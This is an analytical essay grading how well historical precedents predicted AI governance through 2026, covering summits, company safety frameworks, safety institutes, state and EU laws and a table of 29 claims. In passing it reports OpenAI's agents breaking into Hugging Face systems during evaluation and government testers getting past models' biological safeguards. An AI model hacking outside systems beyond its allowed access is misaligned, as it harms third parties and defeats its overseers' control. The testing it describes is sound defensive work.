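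The civilian series seems to have done much better, though its signatures grew partly because more governments were invited. Britain invited fewer than 30 governments to Bletchley, so the declaration could not have gathered 90 signatures there. The UN General Assembly is a fairer test because every member state already belongs to it. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and one by China. Both were general and voluntary, but cyber diplomats had needed far longer to get every country to support a common text.

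### Did the promises become more specific?

International texts on military AI have repeatedly included and then dropped a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. American officials put it in the first version of the Political Declaration in February 2023 and removed it before the formal launch that November. The 2024 Seoul military text included it, but RSIS notes that the A Coruña text did not, even though an expert commission set up after the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on the subject. In a 2025 General Assembly vote on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed country abstained or voted against. The American and Chinese presidents had accepted the principle bilaterally a year earlier, so some of these countries' resistance may be to letting others set the terms.

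The texts on managing military AI have become a little more practical. The signatories at A Coruña affirmed 20 principles on subjects such as testing, training and clear chains of command. They also encouraged governments to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", a condition that lets each government decide what to share. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) is addressed to companies and researchers as well as governments, and its stated aim is to begin putting the earlier principles into practice. It does not create the permanent forum that the expert commission wanted.

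The civilian texts focused less on specific dangers as more countries signed. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul, ministers said they would work to define, by the Paris summit, the level at which a model's risks become severe. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds and gave more attention to access, jobs and energy. The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, or "Chakras", of voluntary principles, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes it as emphasizing the wide sharing of AI's benefits.

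An agreement can gain signatories without becoming weaker. The cyber norms kept their content as support grew from 20 countries in 2015 to the whole UN in 2021. But negotiators wrote those norms before seeking wider support, whereas each AI summit started over with a new text, a new host and often a new subject.

### Did anyone behave differently?

Violations of AI norms are harder to detect than violations of cyber norms. When hackers shut down a power grid, the whole country knows, even if the culprit is uncertain. But most of the military AI principles cover how a government manages its own systems, and outsiders can't see whether an army has tested its targeting software properly.

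The Political Declaration also largely described what the United States already did. The Pentagon had its own rules on autonomous weapons, including a review by senior officials, and updated them in January 2023, a month before the declaration appeared. American compliance would therefore show little about the declaration's influence. Both the Pentagon's rules and Hegseth's "any lawful use" order for military AI contracts fit Deeks's forecast that governments would do most of the work alone.

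Under the Political Declaration, people who use military AI should have enough training to avoid trusting it too much. If over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, American forces made the kind of mistake their government had promised to guard against, though well-trained officers can make it too.

Civilian summits have changed behaviour in at least one way. Several governments set up institutes to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley summit or soon afterwards. But Britain had begun building its own before the summit, so the declaration doesn't fully explain the change.

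### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check their work. The last is that AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

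Much of this repeats the Bletchley declaration, in which governments encouraged developers to be transparent about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities. A prime minister still had to ask for this three years later, which suggests that the declaration had limited effect. Quick incident reporting would be an advance, however, because journalists or investigators could later discover an incident that a company had failed to report.

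Burnham wants to agree the Compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so a text agreed there would have the support of the major powers that the A Coruña declaration lacked. But the G20 works by consensus, so each of them could weaken the text, as they did in the cyber talks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

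Britain is also waiting for an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Experience with cyber norms is a reason to worry about waiting. *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026), a study of how the EU applies the eleven norms, argues that agreement alone does little and that the norms' effect depends mostly on what governments do with them at home. Britain could make incident reporting compulsory for developers operating there without waiting for the G20.

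### Do norms need decades, and does AI allow them?

Supporters of patience can point out that AI diplomacy is moving faster than cyber diplomacy did. Three years after the first cyber group met, diplomats had one failed negotiation and no agreed text. They needed 11 years to agree on the norms and 21 to agree on a permanent forum. If military AI followed the same timetable from 2023, it would get its list of norms in 2034 and its permanent forum in 2044. Hurel notes in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* that the once obscure 2015 norms have become the cornerstone of the UN's cyber work, a development that a critic writing in 2017 would have missed.

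Given Burnham's warning, 2034 looks very late. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he thinks AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and Britain's AI Security Institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Meyer (2026) finds in *Global Cyber Security* that even in cyberspace, technology and great-power rivalry outpaced work on norms.

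The speed of AI development is a stronger objection to some norms than to others. Norms that protect hospitals or make a named officer responsible for a strike still apply when the attacker gets better software, but a list of dangerous capabilities or a testing method may be out of date within a year. Governments could therefore decide early what to protect and leave technical standards to a body that can revise them quickly.

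A bigger problem for the patient view is that the extra time in cyberspace did little to make governments comply with the norms. They spent the decade after 2015 building wider support and better procedures while attacks on infrastructure continued. The Stimson Center makes a fair case that the talks still had value, since they brought rivals together and created a directory of officials to contact in a crisis. But those benefits are not enough for a government that hopes norms will restrain military AI.

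| Expectation | Grade by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will agree on broad voluntary principles | Held | The whole UN accepted general resolutions on civilian AI, and more than 60 countries endorsed military principles in 2024 |
| The principles will gradually become more detailed | Held in part | Military texts say more about testing and oversight, but promises on nuclear control and severe risks have dropped out |
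| Compliance will be weak | Not yet tested | Few of the promises concern conduct that outsiders can check |

The grade for agreement only modestly supports the cyber precedent, because voluntary principles are easy for governments to adopt and most people would have expected some. Deeks deserves more credit for seeing, before the summits began, that cyber diplomacy was a better guide than nuclear arms control. The compliance grade is generous because the AI texts are vague. The cyber norm on infrastructure was at least clear enough for Ukraine and its allies to say that someone had broken it.

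## Did AI safety rules come from scientists, companies or the state?

Companies wrote most of the first detailed safety rules for frontier AI, and governments later made some of them compulsory. The two main precedents worked differently. In genetic engineering, scientists drafted the rules and the American government adopted them within about two years. In aviation and nuclear weapons, according to Allen and Chan's fourth lesson, safety improved once the government created bodies with the money, staff and authority to look after it.

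### How geneticists wrote their own rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of work: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses. No laboratory appears to have ignored the request.

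In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed to replace the pause on experiments with safety conditions. They assigned each class of experiment a level of containment based on its estimated danger. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary good practice. Riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. They advised against the most dangerous experiments.

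The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this scheme in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants, so the scientists' advice became nearly compulsory without a new law. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none.

Scientists who paused their recombinant DNA research lost only a few months and perhaps a publication. The technique was about a year old, few laboratories could use it, and most of those depended on public grants. No investor lost money, since Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, opened only in April 1976. NIH could not compel companies to follow its guidelines, but they did so voluntarily once they entered the field.

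NIH began relaxing the rules within three years, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than feared. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for scientists making rules, but it is weak evidence that such rules prevent disasters, because the risk may have been small from the start.

### What government bodies did for aircraft and nuclear weapons

The US government has licensed pilots and certified aircraft since 1926. Airlines wanted this regulation because passengers' fear of flying hurt their business. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress set up what is now the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft. A separate board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, so every manufacturer can learn from one company's accident. The major American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February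 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person.

The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, all but one before 1969. Government laboratories added coded locks and, later, explosives that were harder to set off by accident. After bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain and Greenland, the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air.

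Allen and Chan's historical claim is plausible, but official bodies deserve only part of the credit, because jet engines, better radar and the decision to fly fewer bombs also helped.

### AI researchers tried to repeat Asilomar

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 called on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but did not specify which experiments needed which precautions, as the 1975 containment levels for recombinant DNA research had. No major funder made grants conditional on following the principles, and the most expensive AI research didn't rely on grants.

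In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had organised the 2017 meeting, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer stopped because of it, and Musk announced his AI company, xAI, that July.

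The letter's signatories asked for much more than Berg had. He wanted scientists to postpone particular experiments while they continued their other work, whereas the signatories wanted companies to stop improving their main product. The geneticists could also borrow from microbiologists, who already knew how to handle dangerous germs, but AI developers were supposed to use the six months to work out shared safety protocols that hardly existed yet.

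In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta made another appeal, asking the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI development, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Unlike the scientists who asked one another to stop in 1974, these workers appealed to the government. That was sensible, because an employee who stops work alone leaves the job to someone else.

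People hoped that researchers could steer AI through shared principles, as geneticists had steered their field, but this has not happened so far. Researchers have influenced the debate, and some run leading companies, but neither the principles nor the pause letter stopped anyone from doing anything.

### Companies made promises and then loosened them

Companies did copy the containment levels. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Its "AI Safety Levels" were modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, which are closely related to NIH's four containment levels of 1976. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks.

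At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish safety frameworks that defined the level at which a model's risks became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could find published frameworks from only 12 of the 20.

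The companies set their own thresholds and could rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, was still citing that clause in September 2026 as a sign of how hard restraint is to sustain. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. He may be right, but a promise that lapses when competitors continue gives little protection in a race, which is where people most wanted it.

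Even so, companies have sometimes chosen to restrict their own products. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Instead it gave access to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

The restriction gave defenders about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on 9 June. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic never stopped developing the technology, so the Mythos release resembles the containment rules of 1975 more than the pause of 1974. The company decided for itself how dangerous the model was and who could use it.

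OpenAI halted parts of its frontier development after its own accident, the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI said its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, was still on hold.

The hacking of outside systems by OpenAI's models might have been avoidable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that company executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before it began. Berg's group, by contrast, paused before anything had gone wrong.

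The companies have partly kept the promise they made in Seoul. Most published a safety framework, and two of the leading ones have delayed a model or a training run at some cost. But eight published nothing that METR could count as a framework, and the strictest promise to stop is no longer in force.

### Altman and Brockman propose a common limit

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). According to Basu, the one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the commitments are voluntary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the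 accord was only "a start".

Two months later, on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed stricter rules in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

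This is close to what the geneticists did in 1975, since it lets work continue once the precautions match the danger. But the geneticists could roughly rank their experiments by risk, and AI developers need an agreed way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

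At each step in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, its loss at that step is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A limit would forbid a company from going below a set perplexity until it could show, for example, that people were still able to monitor what its models did.

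Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. First, developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it misses much of what makes a model capable, and two models with the same loss can end up with very different abilities after that training. Second, loss is easy to game. Third, a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't apply.

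The last of these is the most serious, because the rule could then make AI less safe. Pachocki had suggested using loss with other measurements, which would help, but companies would have to agree on those too.

Even with a good measure, the proposal would have no equivalent of the NIH. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost".

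Amodei published his own plan the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but says developers need to slow down, and he wants a law requiring them to. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without people, and some control over the overall pace.

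He also announced steps that Anthropic would take on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. By comparison, Berg's pause lasted about seven months, in a field where almost nobody was competing for customers.

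The proposal for shared limits is still untested because nobody has adopted any. But the heads of two rival companies now say voluntary restraint is not enough, which was one of the main reasons Allen and Chan wanted government to pay for safety.

### The institutes have people but little power

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. Their histories since then have been very different.

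The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies. Developers voluntarily let it test models before release, but it cannot require access to a model or block its release.

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its job was now to help American companies and guard against burdensome foreign rules, as well as to test models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. In autumn 2026, after Trump told the government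 to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST describes it as the industry's main contact in government, and it works through voluntary agreements and standards.

The centre's access to models has grown. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the original institute in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit its new mission.

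The AI centre's funding has not kept up. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and estimates that even a limited version would need $26 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, spends more than $900 million a year and has roughly 2,800 staff. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thinks the AI centre needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

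In June 2026, a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a permanent legal basis (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that House rules capped the centre's funding in the bill at $20 million, and argues that money alone would probably not give it the authority to do its job.

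The European Union, by contrast, has given its AI Office legal powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These powers came into effect only in August 2026.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | AI Security Institute | CAISSI | AI Office |
| Money | About £66 million a year | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
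| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with no permanent head | More than 125 |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it |
| Power over companies | None | None | Can fine them or order a model off the market |

The American centre has also become more secretive. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. By November the centre had stopped publishing them, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Officials there had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published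 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There is good reason to keep some results private, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon could be dangerous. But air crash investigators improved safety largely by publishing what they found. If the American centre finds a flaw in one company's model and tells only that company and the White House, other developers can't look for the same flaw in their own models.

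Governments have created the bodies Allen and Chan recommended, but have not given any of them money, staff and authority together for long enough to test the advice.

### Did the law tighten, as Leung predicted?

Leung predicted in 2019 that legislation would increasingly constrain AI firms. At the time, the United States had almost no law aimed specifically at AI safety. The three main laws passed since then all cover the most capable models.

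| Law | In force | Main duties for frontier developers | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model rules from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistle-blowers | $1 million per violation |
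| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California's law most resembles the NIH guidelines of 1976. In each case, a government gave some force to safety rules written by the people doing the work. But NIH decided which containment level an experiment needed, while California lets each company choose its own thresholds and then holds it to what it has published, so a company with a vague framework has little to violate. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine equals less than three minutes of Alphabet's planned investment for 2026.

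All three laws are milder than they might have been. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill in 2024, and New York cut its maximum fines sharply before its law took effect. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. They cited the lack of finished technical standards as a reason, though European companies and the American government had also pressed for relief.

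The federal government has spent more effort on stopping state laws than on replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Supporters then failed to get a similar ban into a defence bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override state AI laws.

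Companies have lobbied on both sides. Anthropic supported SB 53. Brockman, who now wants limits on superintelligence, has been the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that promotes industry-friendly AI policy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Wanting one national standard is consistent with opposing separate state laws, but so far the only American laws on frontier safety are state laws.

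The accident at Hugging Face gave federal legislation some momentum. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and hoped for a committee vote in September. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence the same month. Congress had passed neither bill by December, and Amodei was still offering an early outline of what a federal law might contain.

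Leung's forecast of tighter legislation has partly come true. AI companies face more legal duties than in 2019, including in the United States. But her model mostly concerns the US federal government, and Congress has contributed very little to this change. She also expected conflict between firms and the state to intensify after a sudden, frightening event, but Europe, California and New York all legislated before the break-ins of 2026.

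### Has any of this made AI safer?

There is some evidence that government testers have helped fix particular problems. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in a ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Britain's institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

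Some safeguards have also become harder to defeat. In December 2025 the British institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method for getting past the first model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute's testing probably contributed to the improvement, but the companies were working on the problem anyway.

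Having officials test finished models before release might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents did the damage while the company was still evaluating them. This is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would see what happens during development. Anthropic has begun working with some, but companies can end such voluntary arrangements.

Nobody can yet say whether AI has become safer overall, because it has no equivalent of aviation's deaths per mile flown. Developers disclosed more serious incidents in 2026 than in earlier years, but they also ran far more agents and gave them harder tasks. If incidents double while use quadruples, each use is half as risky. Companies also know of incidents they have not disclosed.

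California should provide some of the missing figures. Under SB 53, developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, which must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. The summary won't include how often people use the models, so researchers will still need that number from the companies.

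## Why did some lessons hold and others fail?

Of the 29 claims in the table below, five have held, thirteen have held in part, three have failed, and eight have had no real test. Where the evidence on chips and software differs, the table gives the grade for chips, because governments have enforced their rules there. The table leaves out the National Security Commission's question about which AI norms the United States should lead on, because it isn't a claim.

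| Claim | Kind | Precedent | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies will lead AI development (Allen and Chan) | Forecast | None; a contrast with nuclear technology | Held | Companies own and pay for frontier AI |
| Outright bans on military AI are unrealistic (Allen and Chan) | Forecast | 1899 ban on bombing from the air | Held | Twelve years of talks, no binding limit |
| Nobody can prevent wider military use (Allen and Chan) | Forecast | 1899 ban | Held | Armed forces use AI to find targets |
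| The United States will use export controls (Leung) | Forecast | Satellites, encryption, biological materials | Held | Chip controls since 2022 |
| Governments will agree on broad voluntary principles (Deeks) | Forecast | Cyber norms | Held | UN resolutions and summit texts |
| Governments will consider and enact extraordinary measures (Allen and Chan) | Forecast | Early nuclear decades | Held in part | Many proposals, one borderline measure |
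| States can keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions (Allen and Chan) | Prescription | Nuclear weapons | Held in part | A US-China statement with no means of checking |
| The United States should shape how costly the technology is (Allen and Chan) | Prescription | Biological weapons | Held in part | Computing power is harder for Chinese developers to get |
| Export controls will have limited effect (Leung) | Forecast | Encryption | Held in part | Chips are scarcer in China, but its best models are close behind |
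| Companies and researchers will resist the controls (Leung) | Forecast | Encryption | Held in part | Nvidia resisted; Anthropic wanted stricter controls |
| AI firms will split over working with the state (Leung) | Forecast | Cryptography and aerospace firms | Held in part | They split over terms, and famous firms joined in |
| Researchers will lose influence (Leung) | Forecast | Biotechnology, cryptography | Held in part | Less say over military contracts, more in public debate |
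| The law will increasingly constrain AI firms (Leung) | Forecast | Biotechnology, cryptography | Held in part | Europe and two American states acted; Congress did little |
| The state will set terms for private owners | Forecast | Genetically modified crops | Held in part | One blocked release, but voluntary testing |
| Expert communities can help bring about arms control (Maas) | Forecast | Nuclear arms control | Held in part | Experts set the agenda; states agreed no limits |
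| Military AI will stay accident-prone (Maas) | Warning | Nuclear near misses | Held in part | The Minab strike fits, but its causes are in dispute |
| Governments should create a scientific panel on AI | Prescription | Climate panel | Held in part | A UN panel reports, without governments' approval |
| AI principles will become more detailed | Forecast | Cyber norms | Held in part | More on testing, less on severe risks |
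| AI development has few physical signs (Allen and Chan) | Forecast | None; a contrast with nuclear sites | Failed | Frontier data centres are enormous |
| The state will steer AI as its main funder and customer | Forecast | Aerospace | Failed | Most of the money is private |
| Researchers can steer AI through shared principles | Prescription | 1975 Asilomar conference | Failed | Researchers signed; developers carried on |
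| Arms races can be managed (Allen and Chan) | Forecast | 1899 ban | Not yet tested | No agreement has had to restrain a major power |
| Government must both promote and restrain commerce (Allen and Chan) | Prescription | Nene jet engine | Not yet tested | Licensed H200 sales lasted less than a year |
| Government must set safety goals and fund them (Allen and Chan) | Prescription | All four of their cases | Not yet tested | No body has had money, staff and authority together for long |
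| The US government will run the most advanced AI (Aschenbrenner) | Forecast | Second World War, Covid | Not yet tested | His date has not passed |
| The United States should start a Manhattan Project for AGI (US-China Commission) | Prescription | Manhattan Project | Not yet tested | Congress has not created one |
| Institutions built around norms can slow the spread of military AI (Maas) | Forecast | Nuclear non-proliferation | Not yet tested | No such institution exists |
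| The world will need something like an IAEA (OpenAI) | Prescription | IAEA | Not yet tested | Nobody has built one |
| Compliance with AI norms will be weak (Deeks) | Forecast | Cyber norms | Not yet tested | Outsiders can check few of the promises |

Sixteen of the claims come from two studies, and twelve rest on weapons or war, so the 29 are not independent tests. If nuclear history is a poor guide to AI, that affects many rows at once.

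Several authors also knew one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were strangers. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the study of the Baruch Plan, was one of the two examiners of Leung's thesis. She also thanks Jeffrey Ding, who wrote about electricity with Dafoe, and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who commented on a final draft, in her acknowledgements.

The record is also short, since Allen and Chan published less than nine and a half years before December 2026. In Leung's histories, the commercial phase alone lasted about 9 years for aerospace, 10 for cryptography and 21 for biotechnology. She dated AI's commercial phase from 2013, so AI may only now be entering the contested phase that her predictions are about.

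### Incentives and institutions

Four of the five claims that held depend only on governments or companies pursuing their own interests, without a competitor's consent. Companies expected to profit from AI, armed forces wanted it, the major powers would not give it up, and the US government did not want a rival to have the best chips. The fifth claim concerns voluntary principles, which do need consent, but governments give up very little by agreeing to them. By contrast, the claims about powerful new institutions, such as an inspectorate or a well-funded safety body, are mostly untested.

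Claims about incentives have held up better than others, partly because they can be checked against events sooner. A history of what nuclear inspectors achieved is not much use unless it also explains why rivals would let them in.

Firms' incentives seem to carry over from older technologies better than governments' do. In all three of Leung's cases, firms kept pursuing profit and research funding moved from the state to companies. Leung also modeled the state as having fixed goals, but her cases didn't fully support this. In cryptography, the American government came to care more about economic growth, and in biotechnology it came to care more about military leadership and risk.

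Even predictions based on the profit motive can be wrong if they treat an industry as a single actor. Chip controls deprive Nvidia of customers, but they also make computing scarcer for the Chinese rivals of American AI developers, so the American developers have less reason than Nvidia to oppose the controls.

### Who owns the technology

Private ownership explains two of the three failures fairly well. Aerospace and early genetic engineering depended on public money, and frontier AI does not.

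Part of this was foreseeable in 2019, when there was already good reason to distrust lessons from aerospace. Of Leung's three cases, aerospace fitted her model worst, largely because its firms relied on government contracts. She also classed AI as a "civilian-first" technology, unlike aerospace.

Private ownership explains less about the government's power to restrict firms. Leung thought states might constrain firms less in a civilian-first field, though she said her cases could not test this properly. AI is a counterexample, since the US government restricted exports of AI chips, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and then defended in court its blacklisting of the company. Private ownership seems to matter most when a lesson requires the government to decide what gets built, and much less when it only requires the government to forbid something.

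### Claims too vague to fail

Only three of the 21 claims with an outcome have failed. That is unusually few for political forecasts, partly because of how the claims were worded. "Unrealistic", "increasingly" and "less influential" set no threshold. Nearly half the claims in the table are graded "held in part", which tends to happen when a claim is broad and some part of it came true.

Three of Leung's forecasts mainly give a direction: the law will tighten, the state will use export controls more, and researchers will lose influence. Someone tossing a coin for each would get all three right one time in eight. The forecasts also aren't independent, because a government worried about China is likely to tighten several kinds of rule at once. Still, Leung deserves more credit than a lucky guesser, because she predicted that researchers' influence would fall at a time when it seemed to be rising.

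Vagueness explains only part of the record. The export control forecast held even though it named both an actor and a tool. The hope that researchers could steer AI through shared principles failed, even though it was about as vague as any claim in the table. Vagueness has probably helped lessons avoid failure more than it has helped them clearly succeed.

### Weapons or electricity?

None of the three claims that failed was based on weapons. Of the twelve based on weapons or war, two have held, five have held in part and five are untested. Comparisons with weapons seem to produce many untested claims because they often lead to proposals for treaties, agencies and state projects that governments can put off for decades.

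A better criticism is that studies of weapons address the wrong question. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country's technological leadership depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the economy. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) describes the cases his book uses to support this, from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century, for example, German companies led the chemical industry, but American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. Ding argues that this wider adoption did more for national power, and that it depended on training many ordinary engineers to adapt the machines to each trade.

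Ding and Dafoe applied this reasoning to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), using electricity as their main case. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces broadly and after a delay, and to favour those that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

None of the 29 claims is about how quickly factories, hospitals or offices would adopt AI. If Ding is right, this is a serious gap, because which country gains from AI depends on much more than who builds the best model. It is too early to confirm his theory with AI, since the transitions he studied took decades.

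CNAS's 2018 comparison of AI to electricity has a mixed record. It came with a good warning about adoption. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but at first wanted its planes as spotters for battleships, while the United States and Japan saw that a carrier was a floating airfield. CNAS also listed computing power among the likely sources of national power. It noted that training a model takes far more hardware than running it, so AI might be hard to build but easy to copy. CNAS thus anticipated the later difference between controlling chips and controlling software much better than Leung did, but it did so by looking at how machine learning works, not at the history of electricity.

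CNAS was less accurate about who would compete. It expected a much more multipolar contest than the space race, with countries such as Israel and Singapore well placed to benefit. They may still benefit, but the contest to build the most capable models has so far been mainly between American and Chinese companies.

People might also have used the history of electricity to predict where AI safety rules would come from. Engineers and fire insurers wrote much of the early American wiring code, and state and local governments later gave it legal force. California did something similar when it required AI companies to follow their own published safety frameworks. However, this precedent is easier to pick now that the outcome is known than it would have been in 2017.

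### Elections

The change of president in January 2025 helps explain why the United States dropped the diffusion rule on chips and stopped endorsing the summit texts on military AI. Nobody could have predicted the 2024 election result from nuclear or aerospace precedents.

Leung's model treats the state as a single actor. Voters enter it only through "public concern", and her histories were inconclusive about how much that mattered. Her list of possible additions to the model includes civil society and patent disputes, but not elections.

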